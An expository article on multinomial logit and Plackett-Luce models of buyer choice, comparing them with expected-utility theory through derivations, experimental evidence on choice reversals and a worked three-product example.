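# Multinomial logit and Plackett-Luce models of buyer choice, compared with expected utility

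## Two ways to describe a buyer's choice

Multinomial logit and Plackett-Luce models are statistical models of choice. A logit model gives the probability that a buyer chooses each product on offer, and a Plackett-Luce model gives the probability of each full ranking of the products. Economists use such models to study markets, and marketing researchers use them to find out what shoppers value. Expected-utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, instead identifies the option that is best given what the buyer wants and believes. The two kinds of model therefore often address different questions about the same purchase.

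### The best product

The choice set is the set of products a buyer chooses from on one occasion. It may include an outside option, which is to buy nothing. Each product has attributes, such as quality and price, and a utility function turns these into a single number that is higher for products the buyer likes better. One simple form is weighted additive utility, which multiplies the product's score on each attribute by a weight reflecting how much the buyer cares about that attribute, then adds up the results.

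Suppose a buyer's choice set contains three products, A, B and C. The buyer gives quality a weight of 3 and cheapness a weight of 2. Each product has a score from 0 to 1 on both, and a higher cheapness score means a lower price.

| Product | Quality | Cheapness | Weighted additive utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.3 = 3.3 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.7 = 3.2 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.7 |

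A buyer who maximises this utility buys A, and would buy A again tomorrow if offered the same three products with the same weights. The choice would be the same if A's utility were ahead by 10 instead of 0.1.

Buyers often do not know exactly what they are getting. Decision theorists describe an uncertain product as a lottery, which is a list of possible outcomes and their probabilities. The expected utility of a lottery is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose a refurbished laptop has a 0.8 probability of working, and is worth 10 to the buyer if it works and 0 if it doesn't. Its expected utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. A slower new laptop is worth 7 for certain. An expected-utility maximiser offered these two laptops chooses the refurbished one every time. A product with no uncertainty is a lottery with only one outcome, so its expected utility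 is just its utility. The rule that selects A in the table is therefore a special case of maximising expected utility.

The usual justification for averaging over outcomes, rather than, say, looking only at the worst one, is a theorem from 1944. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms prefers the lottery with the highest expected utility. The economist Ivan Moscati explains in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* that the axioms require a person to have definite preferences between any two gambles, however complicated, to perceive the probabilities without distortion, and to take no pleasure or displeasure in gambling itself. The theory also assumes that preferences are fixed, so a person offered the same two gambles again can choose differently only if both have exactly the same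 expected utility.

Expected utility theory can be read as advice or as prediction. The economist Jacob Marschak argued in 1951 that it indicates how rational people should choose. Three years earlier, Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage had proposed a way to test whether people actually choose that way. A buyer who sometimes picks the second-best product is a problem for the theory as prediction, but not as advice.

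### The same question, asked again

Psychologists had reason to doubt fixed preferences well before economists took an interest. In 1927 Louis Leon Thurstone pointed out that a person who repeatedly compares the same two lights for brightness will sometimes pick one and sometimes the other. He treated the light that people pick more than half the time as the brighter one.

Mosteller and Nogee (1951), in *An Experimental Measurement of Utility*, applied the idea to money. Ten Harvard undergraduates and five Massachusetts National Guardsmen played a form of poker dice with a dollar they received at the start of each session. On each trial, a subject could refuse to play or roll five dice against a displayed hand, winning a stated prize for beating it and losing five cents otherwise. The experimenters announced the true odds. They set the utility of no change at 0 and that of losing five cents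 at −1, so they could calculate a prize's utility from the point at which a subject was indifferent between playing and refusing. If the chance of winning is one in six, indifference means 1/6 × u(prize) − 5/6 = 0, so the prize has a utility of 5.

Indifference has no obvious outward sign, so Mosteller and Nogee offered each gamble repeatedly and called a subject indifferent when the subject accepted it half the time. This definition would hardly work if preferences were perfectly fixed, because a subject would switch from always refusing to always accepting as soon as the prize passed a certain size. Mosteller and Nogee thought that people usually shift gradually from refusing to accepting, and that they are less consistent than the 1944 axioms require. One of the first attempts to measure expected utility therefore already relied on probabilities of choice.

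The experiment worked moderately well. Moscati recounts that the experimenters obtained a utility curve for every subject but one, a student whose answers were too erratic. When they used the curves to predict choices between more complicated gambles, the predictions were right in general direction but "not so good as might be hoped".

Later experimenters repeated questions in larger studies. In *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, Orme and Hey (1994) gave subjects 100 pairs of options to choose between, then repeated the same 100 on a separate occasion. They used the answers to compare expected utility with several more general theories. Any theory that predicts a single answer, including expected utility and its rivals, has difficulty explaining why a subject switches between occasions, so the comparison also needs some account of why answers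 vary.

People sometimes choose differently when they face the same choice again. In *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024) showed 166 people 50 pairs of gambles, each pair four times. After they excluded 11 participants who seemed not to be paying attention and three pairs in which one gamble was plainly better, two answers by the same person to the same question agreed 80.7% of the time. They report 89.8% agreement for a 2001 experiment by Hey, which used a similar set of gambles but compared only neighbouring rounds.

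These reversal rates can be converted into choice probabilities. If a person picks the favoured gamble with probability p, and the two answers are independent, the answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p). A reversal rate of 19.3% then corresponds to a p of about 0.89, and Hey's 10.2% to about 0.95. These values are only rough, because p surely varies from pair to pair and may be close to 1 for some and one half for others. Still, "always A" describes such people poorly even when they clearly favour A, because they sometimes choose the other gamble.

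### Could a fixed preference explain the reversals?

Spicer and colleagues found that repeating questions in the same order made no difference to how consistently people answered. They were testing whether changes in the experiment between one answer and the next could explain inconsistency, since experimenters usually shuffle the questions and people judge a prize partly by what they have just seen. Half of the rounds repeated an earlier order exactly, and nobody learned the outcome of any gamble during the study. *Stochastic Choice Theory* describes the fraction of reversals as substantial whether days or minutes separate the trials. Its first chapter, *Random Utility* (Strzalecki, 2025), treats randomness as a feature of experiments on both perception and economic choice.

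Ties could also explain switching, since a maximiser who is exactly indifferent between two lotteries can switch between them without being inconsistent. But Donald Davidson and Marschak warned in 1959 that if every reversal counts as a tie, ties will turn up nearly everywhere. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, tested how much ties can explain. They showed 308 people in Britain and Germany 15 sets of two to four lotteries, five times each, and let them put off a decision at a small expected cost. About a quarter of the subjects behaved throughout as if they had one stable ranking of the lotteries, and about a fifth behaved throughout as expected-utility maximisers. Roughly half of these consistent people revealed at least one tie. Indifference therefore accounts for some switching, but it doesn't explain how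 most of the subjects behaved.

People's choices might also become more consistent with practice. In Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment, 40% of subjects fitted expected utility in the last round without assuming any ties between options, nearly twice as many as in the first. Spicer and colleagues also found that consistency rose with repetition, but the choices moved closer to simple rules of thumb and no closer to maximising expected value or expected utility. The two results may be compatible, because someone who adopts a rule such as "take the safer gamble" can pass many tests of consistency without weighing up probabilities and prizes.

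Some people switch on purpose, which is awkward for the idea that choices reflect fixed preferences plus accidents. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) first repeated questions about lotteries far apart, and 90% of subjects changed their answer to at least one. They then told subjects that they would ask each question three times in a row, and 71% still varied their answers. Most of these subjects said afterwards that they had done so deliberately, often to hedge. In some questions a subject could pay a small fee to let a simulated coin decide, and 29% did this at least once. An expected-utility maximiser never strictly prefers the coin, since a mixture of two options cannot have a higher expected utility than the better of them.

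Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that deliberate randomising is the main cause of variation in their data. They acknowledge that this conclusion assumes a subject's tastes do not change between one question and its immediate repetition. If tastes can change that fast, the experiment does not settle the matter. In their later survey of this research, *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (2022), they say that preferences also vary and that people also make mistakes. They also describe a case from outside the laboratory, in which a German clearing house for university places required applicants to submit several rankings of universities at the same time, only one of which, picked at random, would count. Fourteen percent of applicants submitted rankings that were inconsistent with each other.

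Reversals occur mostly in difficult choices. Agranov and Ortoleva found them almost exclusively in questions where neither lottery was clearly better, and Spicer and colleagues found more of them when the expected values of the two gambles were close. How to measure difficulty is less clear. The gap in expected value was a good guide for Spicer and colleagues, but the gap in expected utility predicted little in Agranov and Ortoleva's data. This matters for any model, such as the logit, in which the probability of a choice depends only on differences in utility.

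### Where the randomness comes from

Products A, B and C show how quite different causes can lead to the same sales figures.

Tastes may differ between buyers. We can represent this by letting each buyer split a total of 5 differently between the two weights. A buyer who gives quality a weight above about 2.86 does best with A, one between 2 and 2.86 with B, and one below 2 with C. A population with buyers in all three ranges will buy some of each product, even though every buyer consistently maximises utility. The probability that a product is chosen is then the share of the population that buys it.

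One buyer's evaluation may fluctuate. If our buyer's weight on quality slips from 3 to 2.8, and the weight on cheapness rises to 2.2, then A is worth 3.18 and B is worth 3.22. The same person buys A on Monday and B on Tuesday. (Deliberate randomising would look the same in the records, though in that case the evaluation need not have moved.)

Or the analyst may not see everything the buyer sees. Suppose B comes in a colour the buyer likes, which adds 0.2 to its utility and brings it to 3.4. The other product's utility is 3.3, so the buyer takes B every time. An analyst who has data only on quality and cheapness sees a customer choosing the second-best product and, without knowing who likes which colour, can at best attach a probability to each purchase.

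A list of sales with one purchase per customer cannot separate these causes. The repeated-choice experiments keep the person, the prizes and the odds the same, so they show that one person's choices do vary, but not how much they vary in shops. The reversal rate of one in five comes from small gambles in which neither option was plainly better, and someone buying their usual brand of coffee may be far more consistent.

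The buyer's uncertainty about a product is easy to confuse with the analyst's uncertainty about the buyer. The buyer of the refurbished laptop did not know whether it would work, so the expected utility calculation used a probability of 0.8 that it would. The calculation still gave a definite choice, so the probability that this buyer takes the laptop is 1. If an analyst does not know how much the buyer values a working laptop, the choice itself is uncertain to the analyst, and a model of choice probabilities describes that uncertainty. When both kinds of uncertainty are present in the same purchase, the two methods can be used together by calculating each product's expected utility and modeling how the probability of choosing the product rises with it.

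The buyer faces no uncertainty about A, B and C, so only the step from utilities to probabilities remains. Strict maximisation gives A every sale. But B's utility is only 0.1 lower than A's, and the choice between them is hard because B is worse on quality and better on price. C's utility is 0.6 lower than A's, which seems a more serious disadvantage, though buyers might still choose it sometimes. If A does not win every sale, what share should go to B, and what share to C?

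## From random utility to the logit formula

One way to divide the sales between A, B and C comes from the psychology of perception. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone explained why people's comparisons vary by supposing that each sample, such as a weight or a piece of handwriting, impresses the judge more strongly on some occasions than on others. The judge picks whichever sample makes the stronger impression at the time. Thurstone defined the scale so that impressions of any one sample follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) around a typical value.

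In the simplest version of the model, called Case V, the impressions of every sample are equally variable. How often a judge prefers one sample to another then shows how far apart their typical values are. Suppose a judge prefers the first of two essays 75% of the time. A table of the normal distribution converts 75% into 0.674, so the typical values differ by 1.414 × 0.674 = 0.95 times the standard deviation of the impressions of a single essay. The factor 1.414 is the square root of 2, which appears because the impressions of both essays vary.

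Economists were slow to describe shoppers this way. In 1936, Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen wrote about the probability that a consumer prefers one alternative to another, and treated the standard theory of fixed preferences as the limiting case in which the consumer has plenty of time to decide. But according to Lenfant's history of these early models, *Probabilising the consumer* (2018), other economists hardly mentioned the idea before 1950. In 1960, Marschak, working partly with H. D. Block, brought Thurstone's model into economics by treating the impressions as utilities.

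The result is a random utility model. The utility of product i is

U_i = V_i + ε_i

where V_i is the product's systematic utility, which is not random, and ε_i is a random part that I will call the error for now, whatever causes it. The buyer chooses the product with the highest total U. For A, B and C, we can use the weighted additive utilities as the systematic utilities, so V is 3.3, 3.2 and 2.7. B outsells A among buyers whose error for B exceeds their error for A by more than 0.1, and the model needs only a distribution for the errors to determine how many such buyers there are.

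If the errors are normal, the probability that a buyer chooses a given product has a simple formula when there are two products, but with three or more it is an integral with no convenient closed form. In *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976), the economist Daniel McFadden judged a general model with normal errors impractical for more than four alternatives. Computers have since made such integrals much easier, but a different error distribution avoids them altogether.

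### The derivation

A random number has the standard Gumbel distribution if the probability that it is no larger than x is

F(x) = exp(−exp(−x))

where exp(x) means e raised to the power x. The distribution leans to one side. About one draw in fifteen is below −1, and almost none are below −2, but about one in twenty is above 3. Its mean is 0.577 and its standard deviation is 1.28. (Psychologists often call it the double exponential distribution, and McFadden's early papers call it the Weibull, a name that now usually means something else.)

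Suppose the errors of A, B and C are independent draws from this distribution. We want the probability that A has the highest utility. Let a = exp(V_A), b = exp(V_B) and c = exp(V_C).

First, fix some level of utility u and ask how likely B is to fall short of it. B's utility is below u when its error is below u − V_B, which has probability

exp(−exp(V_B − u)) = exp(−b × exp(−u)).

If we write t for exp(−u), this is exp(−bt). In the same way, C's utility is below u with probability exp(−ct).

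Next, we need the probability density of A's utility at u. The probability that A's utility is below u is exp(−a × exp(−u)), and differentiating this with respect to u gives

a × t × exp(−at).

A wins with a utility of u if its utility is u and the other two are lower. The errors are independent, so we can multiply:

a × t × exp(−at) × exp(−bt) × exp(−ct) = a × t × exp(−(a + b + c)t).

Finally, we add up over every possible u. Since t = exp(−u), a small change du in u changes t by −t du. The integral over all u therefore becomes an integral over t from 0 to infinity, and the factor t disappears:

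P(A) = ∫ a × exp(−(a + b + c)t) dt = a / (a + b + c).

Written out in full, this is the logit formula:

P(A) = exp(V_A) / [exp(V_A) + exp(V_B) + exp(V_C)].

The same steps work for any number of products. Each additional competitor introduces one exponential factor, which adds one term to the sum in the denominator.

The values of exp(V) are 27.1 for A, 24.5 for B and 14.9 for C, and they sum to 66.5. A therefore gets 40.8% of sales, B gets 36.9% and C gets 22.4%. A is still the most popular product, but most buyers choose B or C.

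The psychologists Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley found a proof that makes the formula easier to picture. If an error has the Gumbel distribution, then exp(−error) is distributed like the waiting time for an event that is equally likely to happen at any moment, such as a click from a Geiger counter. Suppose each of the three products has its own counter, and the counters click at average rates of 27.1, 24.5 and 14.9 per minute. Choosing the product with the highest utility is then equivalent to choosing the counter that clicks first. A's counter makes 40.8% of the clicks, so it has a 40.8% chance of making the first one.

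With only two products, the formula simplifies to 1 / (1 + exp(−(V_A − V_B))), the S-shaped logistic curve. Buyers then choose A over B 52.5% of the time, compared with 52.2% if the errors were normal with the same standard deviation. For A against C, the figures are 64.6% with logit and 63.0% with normal errors. It would take a great many choices between pairs to tell the two distributions apart.

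### Is the Gumbel distribution the only one that works?

The Gumbel distribution makes the integral come out neatly. It is also the only possible distribution for the errors if the logit formula is right and they meet certain conditions.

The question arose because the psychologist R. Duncan Luce had reached the same formula in 1959 from an axiom about choice probabilities, without mentioning errors. Luce asked which errors would make Thurstone's model agree with the axiom, and Holman and Marley showed that Gumbel errors do. McFadden and the psychologist John Yellott then proved independently that, under some additional technical assumptions, no other errors would. *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1974), the published version of McFadden (1972), contains McFadden's proof and introduced the logit model to many economists.

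Yellott (1977) proves the sharpest version of the result in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*. Suppose that the errors of all products are independent and have the same distribution, and that a larger advantage in V always gives a product a larger probability of being chosen. If this model produces the logit formula for choices from three products and from each pair of them, whatever their systematic utilities, then the errors have a Gumbel distribution, though its mean and spread may differ from those of the standard Gumbel.

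Choices between pairs cannot identify the distribution of the errors, because they depend only on the difference between two errors, and more than one distribution produces differences that follow the logistic curve exactly. Yellott mentions one whose formula takes up at least a page, and says nobody would be tempted to build a theory of choice on it. A third product matters because a choice among three compares one product's error with two others at the same time.

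Choices among three products are enough to identify the Gumbel distribution, but not every error distribution. Yellott had conjectured that three would always be enough. A year later, Yellott (1978) disproved this in *On a functional equation related to Thurstone models* by constructing infinitely many pairs of different error distributions that no experiment with three options can tell apart. The Gumbel result still holds because it relies on a mathematical property that these examples lack.

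The theorem also depends heavily on the errors being independent. Suppose a shopper's good mood adds the same random amount to the utility of everything in the shop. The errors are then no longer independent, and their individual distributions may not be Gumbel, but the shopper still makes the same choices. If errors can be correlated, we cannot infer the distribution of any one of them from choices.

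A mood that shifts the utility of every option equally doesn't change the choice probabilities, but other correlations between the errors can. For example, a buyer might give quality a weight of 3.5 instead of the average 3, and cheapness a weight of 1.5 instead of 2, which raises the utility of A by 0.3 and lowers the utility of C by 0.3. If an analyst calculates V from the average weights, these differences become part of the error, so the errors of A and C tend to move in opposite directions. A population whose weights vary in this way violates the independence assumption behind the logit formula, even if every buyer is perfectly consistent. I think independence is a much bigger assumption than the exact shape of the error distribution, since normal and Gumbel errors give such similar choice probabilities for pairs.

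Yellott gives a more intuitive reason to choose the Gumbel. Suppose someone takes one drink from a tray holding a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk. If the tray instead held ten identical copies of each drink and the person could still take only one, it seems reasonable that the probability of taking coffee should not change. When every cup and glass gets its own independent error, that probability stays the same for any number of copies only if the errors have a Gumbel distribution.

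The best of the ten coffees is the one with the largest error. The largest of ten Gumbel draws is itself a Gumbel draw, shifted up by the logarithm of 10, or about 2.3. The shift is the same for coffee, tea and milk, so the odds between them don't change. If errors had a maximum, then with many cups of each drink, the best cup of each would have an error close to that maximum, and the drink with the highest V would win almost every time. The argument is less persuasive if identical cups ought to have identical errors, because ten copies would then be no different from one.

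### What the numbers in V mean

Adding 10 to the systematic utility V of every option leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies each term in the logit formula by exp(10), which cancels. Only differences in V matter, so an analyst can set any one option's V to 0 and measure the others from there. For example, if the outside option of buying nothing has a V of 0, a buyer chooses a product with a V of 1 over it with odds of e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1.

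The size of the errors matters too. Suppose we keep V as it is but divide every error by a positive number s. The buyer chooses the product with the highest V + ε/s, which is also the product with the highest sV + ε. The derivation then gives

P(A) = exp(s × V_A) / [exp(s × V_A) + exp(s × V_B) + exp(s × V_C)].

The number s is called the scale. The standard deviation of the errors, in the same units as V, is 1.28/s, so a larger scale means smaller errors. The shares of A, B and C change as follows.

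| Scale | Standard deviation of the errors | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 1.28 | 40.8% | 36.9% | 22.4% |
| 2 | 0.64 | 47.2% | 38.6% | 14.2% |
| 10 | 0.13 | 73.0% | 26.8% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 0.013 | More than 99.9% | Less than 0.1% | Almost 0 |

As the scale grows, the buyer's choices approach exact maximisation. At a scale of 0, utility has no effect and the buyer chooses at random. As the scale increases from 0, B's share rises at first, because B gains more from C than it loses to A. It then falls. At a scale of 10, C has almost no sales while B still has over a quarter, because C's utility is 0.6 below A's and B's is only 0.1 below.

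Unlike strict maximisation, the logit model takes the size of A's lead into account. With a scale of 1, a lead of 0.1 gives odds of 1.1 to 1, and a lead of 10 gives odds of about 22,000 to 1. Choice frequencies therefore contain information about how much better one product is than another. According to Lenfant, Marschak was interested in probabilistic choice partly because it might provide a way to measure utility on a numerical scale.

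But we cannot separate the scale from V using choices alone. Only the product s × V appears in the formula, so weights of 3 and 2 with a scale of 10 predict the same sales as weights of 30 and 20 with a scale of 1. Analysts usually set the scale to 1, so the weights they estimate include it. Thurstone had handled the same ambiguity by using one sample's typical value as the zero and the spread of impressions of that sample as the unit.

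Logit weights are estimated relative to the size of the random errors in utility, so they are hard to compare between groups. Suppose an analyst estimates weights of 3 and 2 on two attributes for customers in one shop, and 6 and 4 for customers in another. The second group may care twice as much about both attributes, or its errors may be half as large. The ratio of the two weights is 1.5 in both shops and doesn't depend on the size of the errors, so it is safer to compare ratios than weights.

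### Taste or error?

So far, the random part of utility could represent anything. Our interpretation of it doesn't affect the formula, but it matters a great deal when we assess how well buyers are doing.

*The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' explanation of that year's Nobel prize in economics, contrasts McFadden's view of choice with that of psychologists such as Thurstone and Luce, who treated an individual's choices as inherently random. McFadden instead assumed that each individual's choice is deterministic but looks random to the analyst, who lacks information about the person and the products. In ACCESS Magazine, McFadden recalls reasoning from a distribution of tastes in the population. The attributes of the alternatives, such as cost, determine where in this distribution people switch from one alternative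 to another.

In McFadden's interpretation, the random part is real taste that the analyst does not see, like the liking for B's colour in the earlier example. Every buyer maximises utility, and U is the utility the buyer actually gets. An expected-utility model built with full information about each buyer would predict every purchase correctly. The logit model describes the same buyers as seen by an analyst with less information.

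On another reading, the random part is error. V is what the product is really worth to the buyer, and ε is a misjudgement or a slip of attention at the moment of choice. Someone who buys C has made a mistake that costs 0.6. (Some economists derive the logit formula from the costs of information or of choosing precisely, which makes such errors partly deliberate.)

We can calculate how well the average buyer does on each reading.

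If the random part is taste, we need the average of the highest U. This turns out to be easy, because the highest of several Gumbel utilities also has a Gumbel distribution. The probability that A, B and C are all below u is

exp(−at) × exp(−bt) × exp(−ct) = exp(−(a + b + c)t),

where t is again exp(−u). This is the distribution of a single product whose systematic utility is the logarithm of a + b + c. That logarithm is known as the log-sum:

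log-sum = ln[exp(V_A) + exp(V_B) + exp(V_C)].

Here it is ln(66.5), or about 4.20. This equals buyers' average utility if we subtract 0.577, the mean of the standard Gumbel, from every error so that the errors average zero. The subtraction changes no choices and makes V the average value of each product in the population. Without it, average utility would be 0.577 higher.

If the random part is error, we average V itself, using the shares as weights:

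0.408 × 3.3 + 0.369 × 3.2 + 0.224 × 2.7 = 3.13.

A buyer who always chose A would get 3.30, so mistakes cost the average buyer 0.17.

The average utility of 4.20 is higher than the systematic utility of any product because buyers also have their own reasons for choosing a product, which the random part captures. This average is the same for buyers of all three products. Among buyers of C, the random part for C averages 1.50, which raises its utility from 2.7 to 4.20. Among buyers of A, the random part for A averages 0.90, which raises its utility from 3.3 to 4.20. C sells less than A because fewer people like it enough to choose it.

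The two readings can lead to opposite advice. Suppose a shop is deciding whether to stop selling C. Without C, A gets 52.5% of sales and B 47.5%. If the random part is taste, average utility falls from 4.20 to 3.94, since some people lose a product they liked. If it is error, average utility rises from 3.13 to 3.25, since nobody can buy C by mistake. Selling only A would bring the average to 3.30 on both readings, which is a large loss if the random part is taste and a small gain if it is error.

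The two readings converge as the scale grows. At a scale of 10, the average utility, in the original units of V, is 3.33 if the random part is taste and 3.27 if it is error. The first figure is the log-sum, which at any scale s is ln[exp(s × V_A) + exp(s × V_B) + exp(s × V_C)]/s. In the limit, both averages are 3.30 because the random part vanishes.

I would be careful with the log-sum when products are similar. If a shop starts selling A under a second label, and the model gives the new version its own independent error, the log-sum rises from 4.20 to 4.54. That gain would be sensible if the new version differed in ways that some buyers liked, but it is an artefact of assuming independence if only the label differs.

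### Why choices do not settle it

Both readings use the same V and the same distribution of ε, so they give every product the same probability in every choice set. Any record of single purchases is therefore equally likely under either reading, and a larger sample or data from the same market at many different prices would not help an analyst determine which is right.

McFadden points out that, in Thurstone's model, someone who draws new utilities at random for each purchase and picks the option with the highest behaves, statistically, like a series of people drawn from a population whose members have different but fixed utilities. Economists found the model appealing because this second description is consistent with ordinary economic theory. Thurstone had already applied the model to groups as well as individuals, and thought this was safe for practical purposes unless the group was "split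 in some curious way with prejudices" about the things they were judging.

Repeated purchases by the same person can help distinguish fixed tastes from random variation between purchases. If tastes are fixed and differ only between people, a buyer offered A, B and C a second time will always choose the same product. If each purchase uses an independent draw, the two choices will match 35% of the time (0.408² + 0.369² + 0.224²). The laboratory reversals rule out fixed tastes as the whole explanation, but they do not establish whether the variation is error. A person who switches from A to B may have misjudged one of them, or may have wanted something different the second time. People who randomise on purpose fit neither description well.

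Some patterns of choice would rule out both readings. Suppose 80% of a population chooses A over B, 80% chooses B over C, and 80% chooses C over A. A fixed ranking of the three products can agree with at most two of these preferences, so in a population of maximisers the three percentages can add up to at most 200%. Here they add up to 240%. McFadden describes a general test of this kind, which he developed with Marcel Richter, but it becomes computationally intractable with more than a few products.

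Bhattacharya (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Binary Choice Models*, found that choice probabilities between two alternatives are consistent with a population of different utility maximisers exactly when they satisfy two restrictions. These resemble the Slutsky conditions that economists use to test ordinary demand for goods. The result does not assume a particular distribution of tastes, so an analyst can check for utility maximisation without assuming Gumbel errors.

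The logit formula always passes such a test, because a population of maximisers with Gumbel tastes can produce it. But people who make Gumbel errors produce exactly the same probabilities, so passing is not evidence that the random part is taste. In our example, 52.5% choose A over B, 62.2% choose B over C and 35.4% choose C over A, which adds up to 150%. These choices could come from contented buyers with varied tastes or from careless buyers who all ought to have bought A.

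To tell taste from error, we need other evidence or an assumption about what buyers are trying to achieve. For example, the shop could show everyone who bought C the three products again, with prices and quality scores side by side, and let them exchange C for free. We would expect many buyers to switch to A if their purchases were mistakes, but to keep C if they reflected taste. This test would not be conclusive, because tastes can change between the purchase and the exchange, and a careless buyer may not bother to look again. The random part may also be due partly to taste and partly to error, in which case the average buyer's utility is between 3.13 and 4.20.

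## Luce's choice axiom and Plackett-Luce rankings

The second way to derive the logit formula is from Luce's 1959 axiom, which links a person's choices from a large set to the same person's choices from a smaller one.

For A, B and C, Luce's choice axiom requires that

P(A from A, B, C) = P(A or B from A, B, C) × P(A from A, B).

Under Luce's choice axiom, the buyer chooses as if first settling on "A or B" and then choosing between those two without C. The logit shares satisfy this. A and B together get 77.63% of sales, and A gets 52.50% when only A and B are on offer. Multiplying the two gives 0.7763 × 0.5250 = 0.4076, which is A's share of 40.8%. The axiom requires this relationship to hold for every choice set and every smaller set inside it.

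If we write the equation for B as well and divide the first equation by the second, the factor P(A or B from A, B, C) cancels:

P(A from A, B, C) / P(B from A, B, C) = P(A from A, B) / P(B from A, B).

The odds between A and B are therefore the same whether or not C is available, a property called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021) shows that this property is equivalent to Luce's choice axiom. In the example, the odds of A over B are 1.105 to 1 in both choice sets, and A and B each lose 22.4% of their sales when C is added. Equal percentage losses are hard to believe if C is nearly a copy of B, but they are a natural starting assumption if the three products are quite different.

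### From constant odds to weights

Constant odds imply the logit formula, provided that a buyer offered any two products has some chance of choosing either. De Palma and Kilani (2023) prove this in a few lines in *Best, worst, and best&worst choice probabilities for logit and reverse logit models*.

Let w_i be the probability of choosing product i from the full range of products. Take any smaller choice set S that contains i. For every other product j in S, constant odds mean that

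P(j from S) = P(i from S) × w_j / w_i.

The probabilities in S must add up to 1. Adding them gives P(i from S) × (sum of all the w's in S) / w_i = 1, so

P(i from S) = w_i / (sum of all the w's in S).

Each product i has a positive weight w_i, and its share is w_i divided by the sum of all the products' weights. If V_i is the logarithm of w_i, then w_i = exp(V_i), and substituting this into the share gives the logit formula.

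The weights in this proof are the market shares 0.408, 0.369 and 0.224, and their logarithms are −0.90, −1.00 and −1.50. These are the old values of 3.3, 3.2 and 2.7, each reduced by 4.20, so they predict the same choices.

This V only summarises choice probabilities. Luce's axiom does not require V to be a weighted sum of quality and cheapness, or even buyers to maximise anything. Writing V as weighted additive utility adds a separate assumption, and either the axiom or that assumption could be right without the other.

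### How close the axiom is to maximisation

In 1977, Luce called the axiom "a canon of probabilistic rationality" and compared it to a principle of the economist Kenneth Arrow about choices that involve no chance. Arrow's principle is that removing products the buyer would not have chosen leaves the choice unchanged. Any buyer who picks the best product by a fixed ranking obeys this principle.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues dropped the assumption that every product has some chance of being chosen. They proved that a buyer satisfies Luce's axiom if and only if the buyer chooses only from the products ranked best by some fixed preference and, when several tie for best, picks among them with logit probabilities.

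Someone who always maximises expected utility and breaks ties in this consistent way therefore satisfies Luce's axiom completely. The logit model differs from expected utility in the other assumption, that every product has some chance of being bought. Suppose the shop adds a product D with a quality score of 0.2 and a cheapness score of 0.8, which makes it worse than C on both. Its V is 2.2, and the logit formula gives it 11.9% of sales. No maximiser who cares only about quality and price would buy D, so its buyers must either like something about it that the analyst cannot see or be making a mistake.

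### Rankings as repeated choices

The axiom also leads to a model of whole rankings, the Plackett-Luce model, which the statistician Robin Plackett described in 1975. A logit choice from all the options determines first place, a logit choice from the remaining options determines second place, and so on. Economists call the model the rank-ordered logit and marketing researchers call it the exploded logit, according to the manual for Stata's *cmrologit* command, which fits it. With only two options, a ranking is a single choice, and the model reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

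A buyer ranks A, B and C in that order by choosing A from all three, which has probability 0.408, and then choosing B over C, which has probability 0.622. The probability of the ranking is 0.408 × 0.622 = 0.254. The probabilities of the other five rankings are calculated the same way.

| Ranking | First choice × second choice | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.408 × 0.622 | 25.4% |
| A, C, B | 0.408 × 0.378 | 15.4% |
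| B, A, C | 0.369 × 0.646 | 23.8% |
| B, C, A | 0.369 × 0.354 | 13.1% |
| C, A, B | 0.224 × 0.525 | 11.7% |
| C, B, A | 0.224 × 0.475 | 10.6% |

The ranking that agrees with the utilities is the most common, but three buyers in four give a different one. A is ahead of B in the first, second and fifth rows. Their probabilities add up to 52.5%, which is also the probability that a buyer chooses A when A and B are the only products.

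If a buyer's utilities have independent Gumbel errors, listing the products from highest utility to lowest produces the same ranking probabilities as making these choices one at a time. The Geiger counters illustrate why. A counter has no memory, so once A's has clicked first, the chance that B's clicks before C's is the same as if both had just been switched on. The order in which all three counters first click is therefore a Plackett-Luce ranking.

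### What a ranking adds to a purchase

When a person buys A instead of B or C, the purchase shows that A came first, but not which of the other two would have come second. A full ranking shows both. Yan and Yoo (2014), in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, describe this extra information as an increase in sample size, because an analyst can "explode" each ranking into a series of choices from shrinking choice sets.

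The later choices in a ranking carry less information than the first because they involve fewer products. Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data can determine a model's parameters, quantifies the difference. If three products are equally attractive, the choice of second place carries three quarters as much information about their utilities as the choice of first place, so one full ranking is equivalent to 1.75 purchases. A list of the top five out of ten equally attractive products is equivalent to about 4.8 purchases. Both figures assume that the Plackett-Luce model is right.

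People often rank only their favourites. The probability of such a partial ranking is the product of the logit probabilities for the places they filled. The unranked products still appear in every denominator because they were available at each choice. For someone who names only a favourite from the three products, the probability that it is A is 40.8%, which equals the combined probability of the two full rankings that begin with A.

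Analysts usually work with the logarithm of the probability. Each place in a ranking then contributes

V of the product in that place − ln(sum of exp(V) over the products not yet ranked).

The log-likelihood sums these terms over all places and all people, and the analyst finds the V's that maximize it. Leaving out the lower places makes the estimates less precise but introduces no bias if the model is correct.

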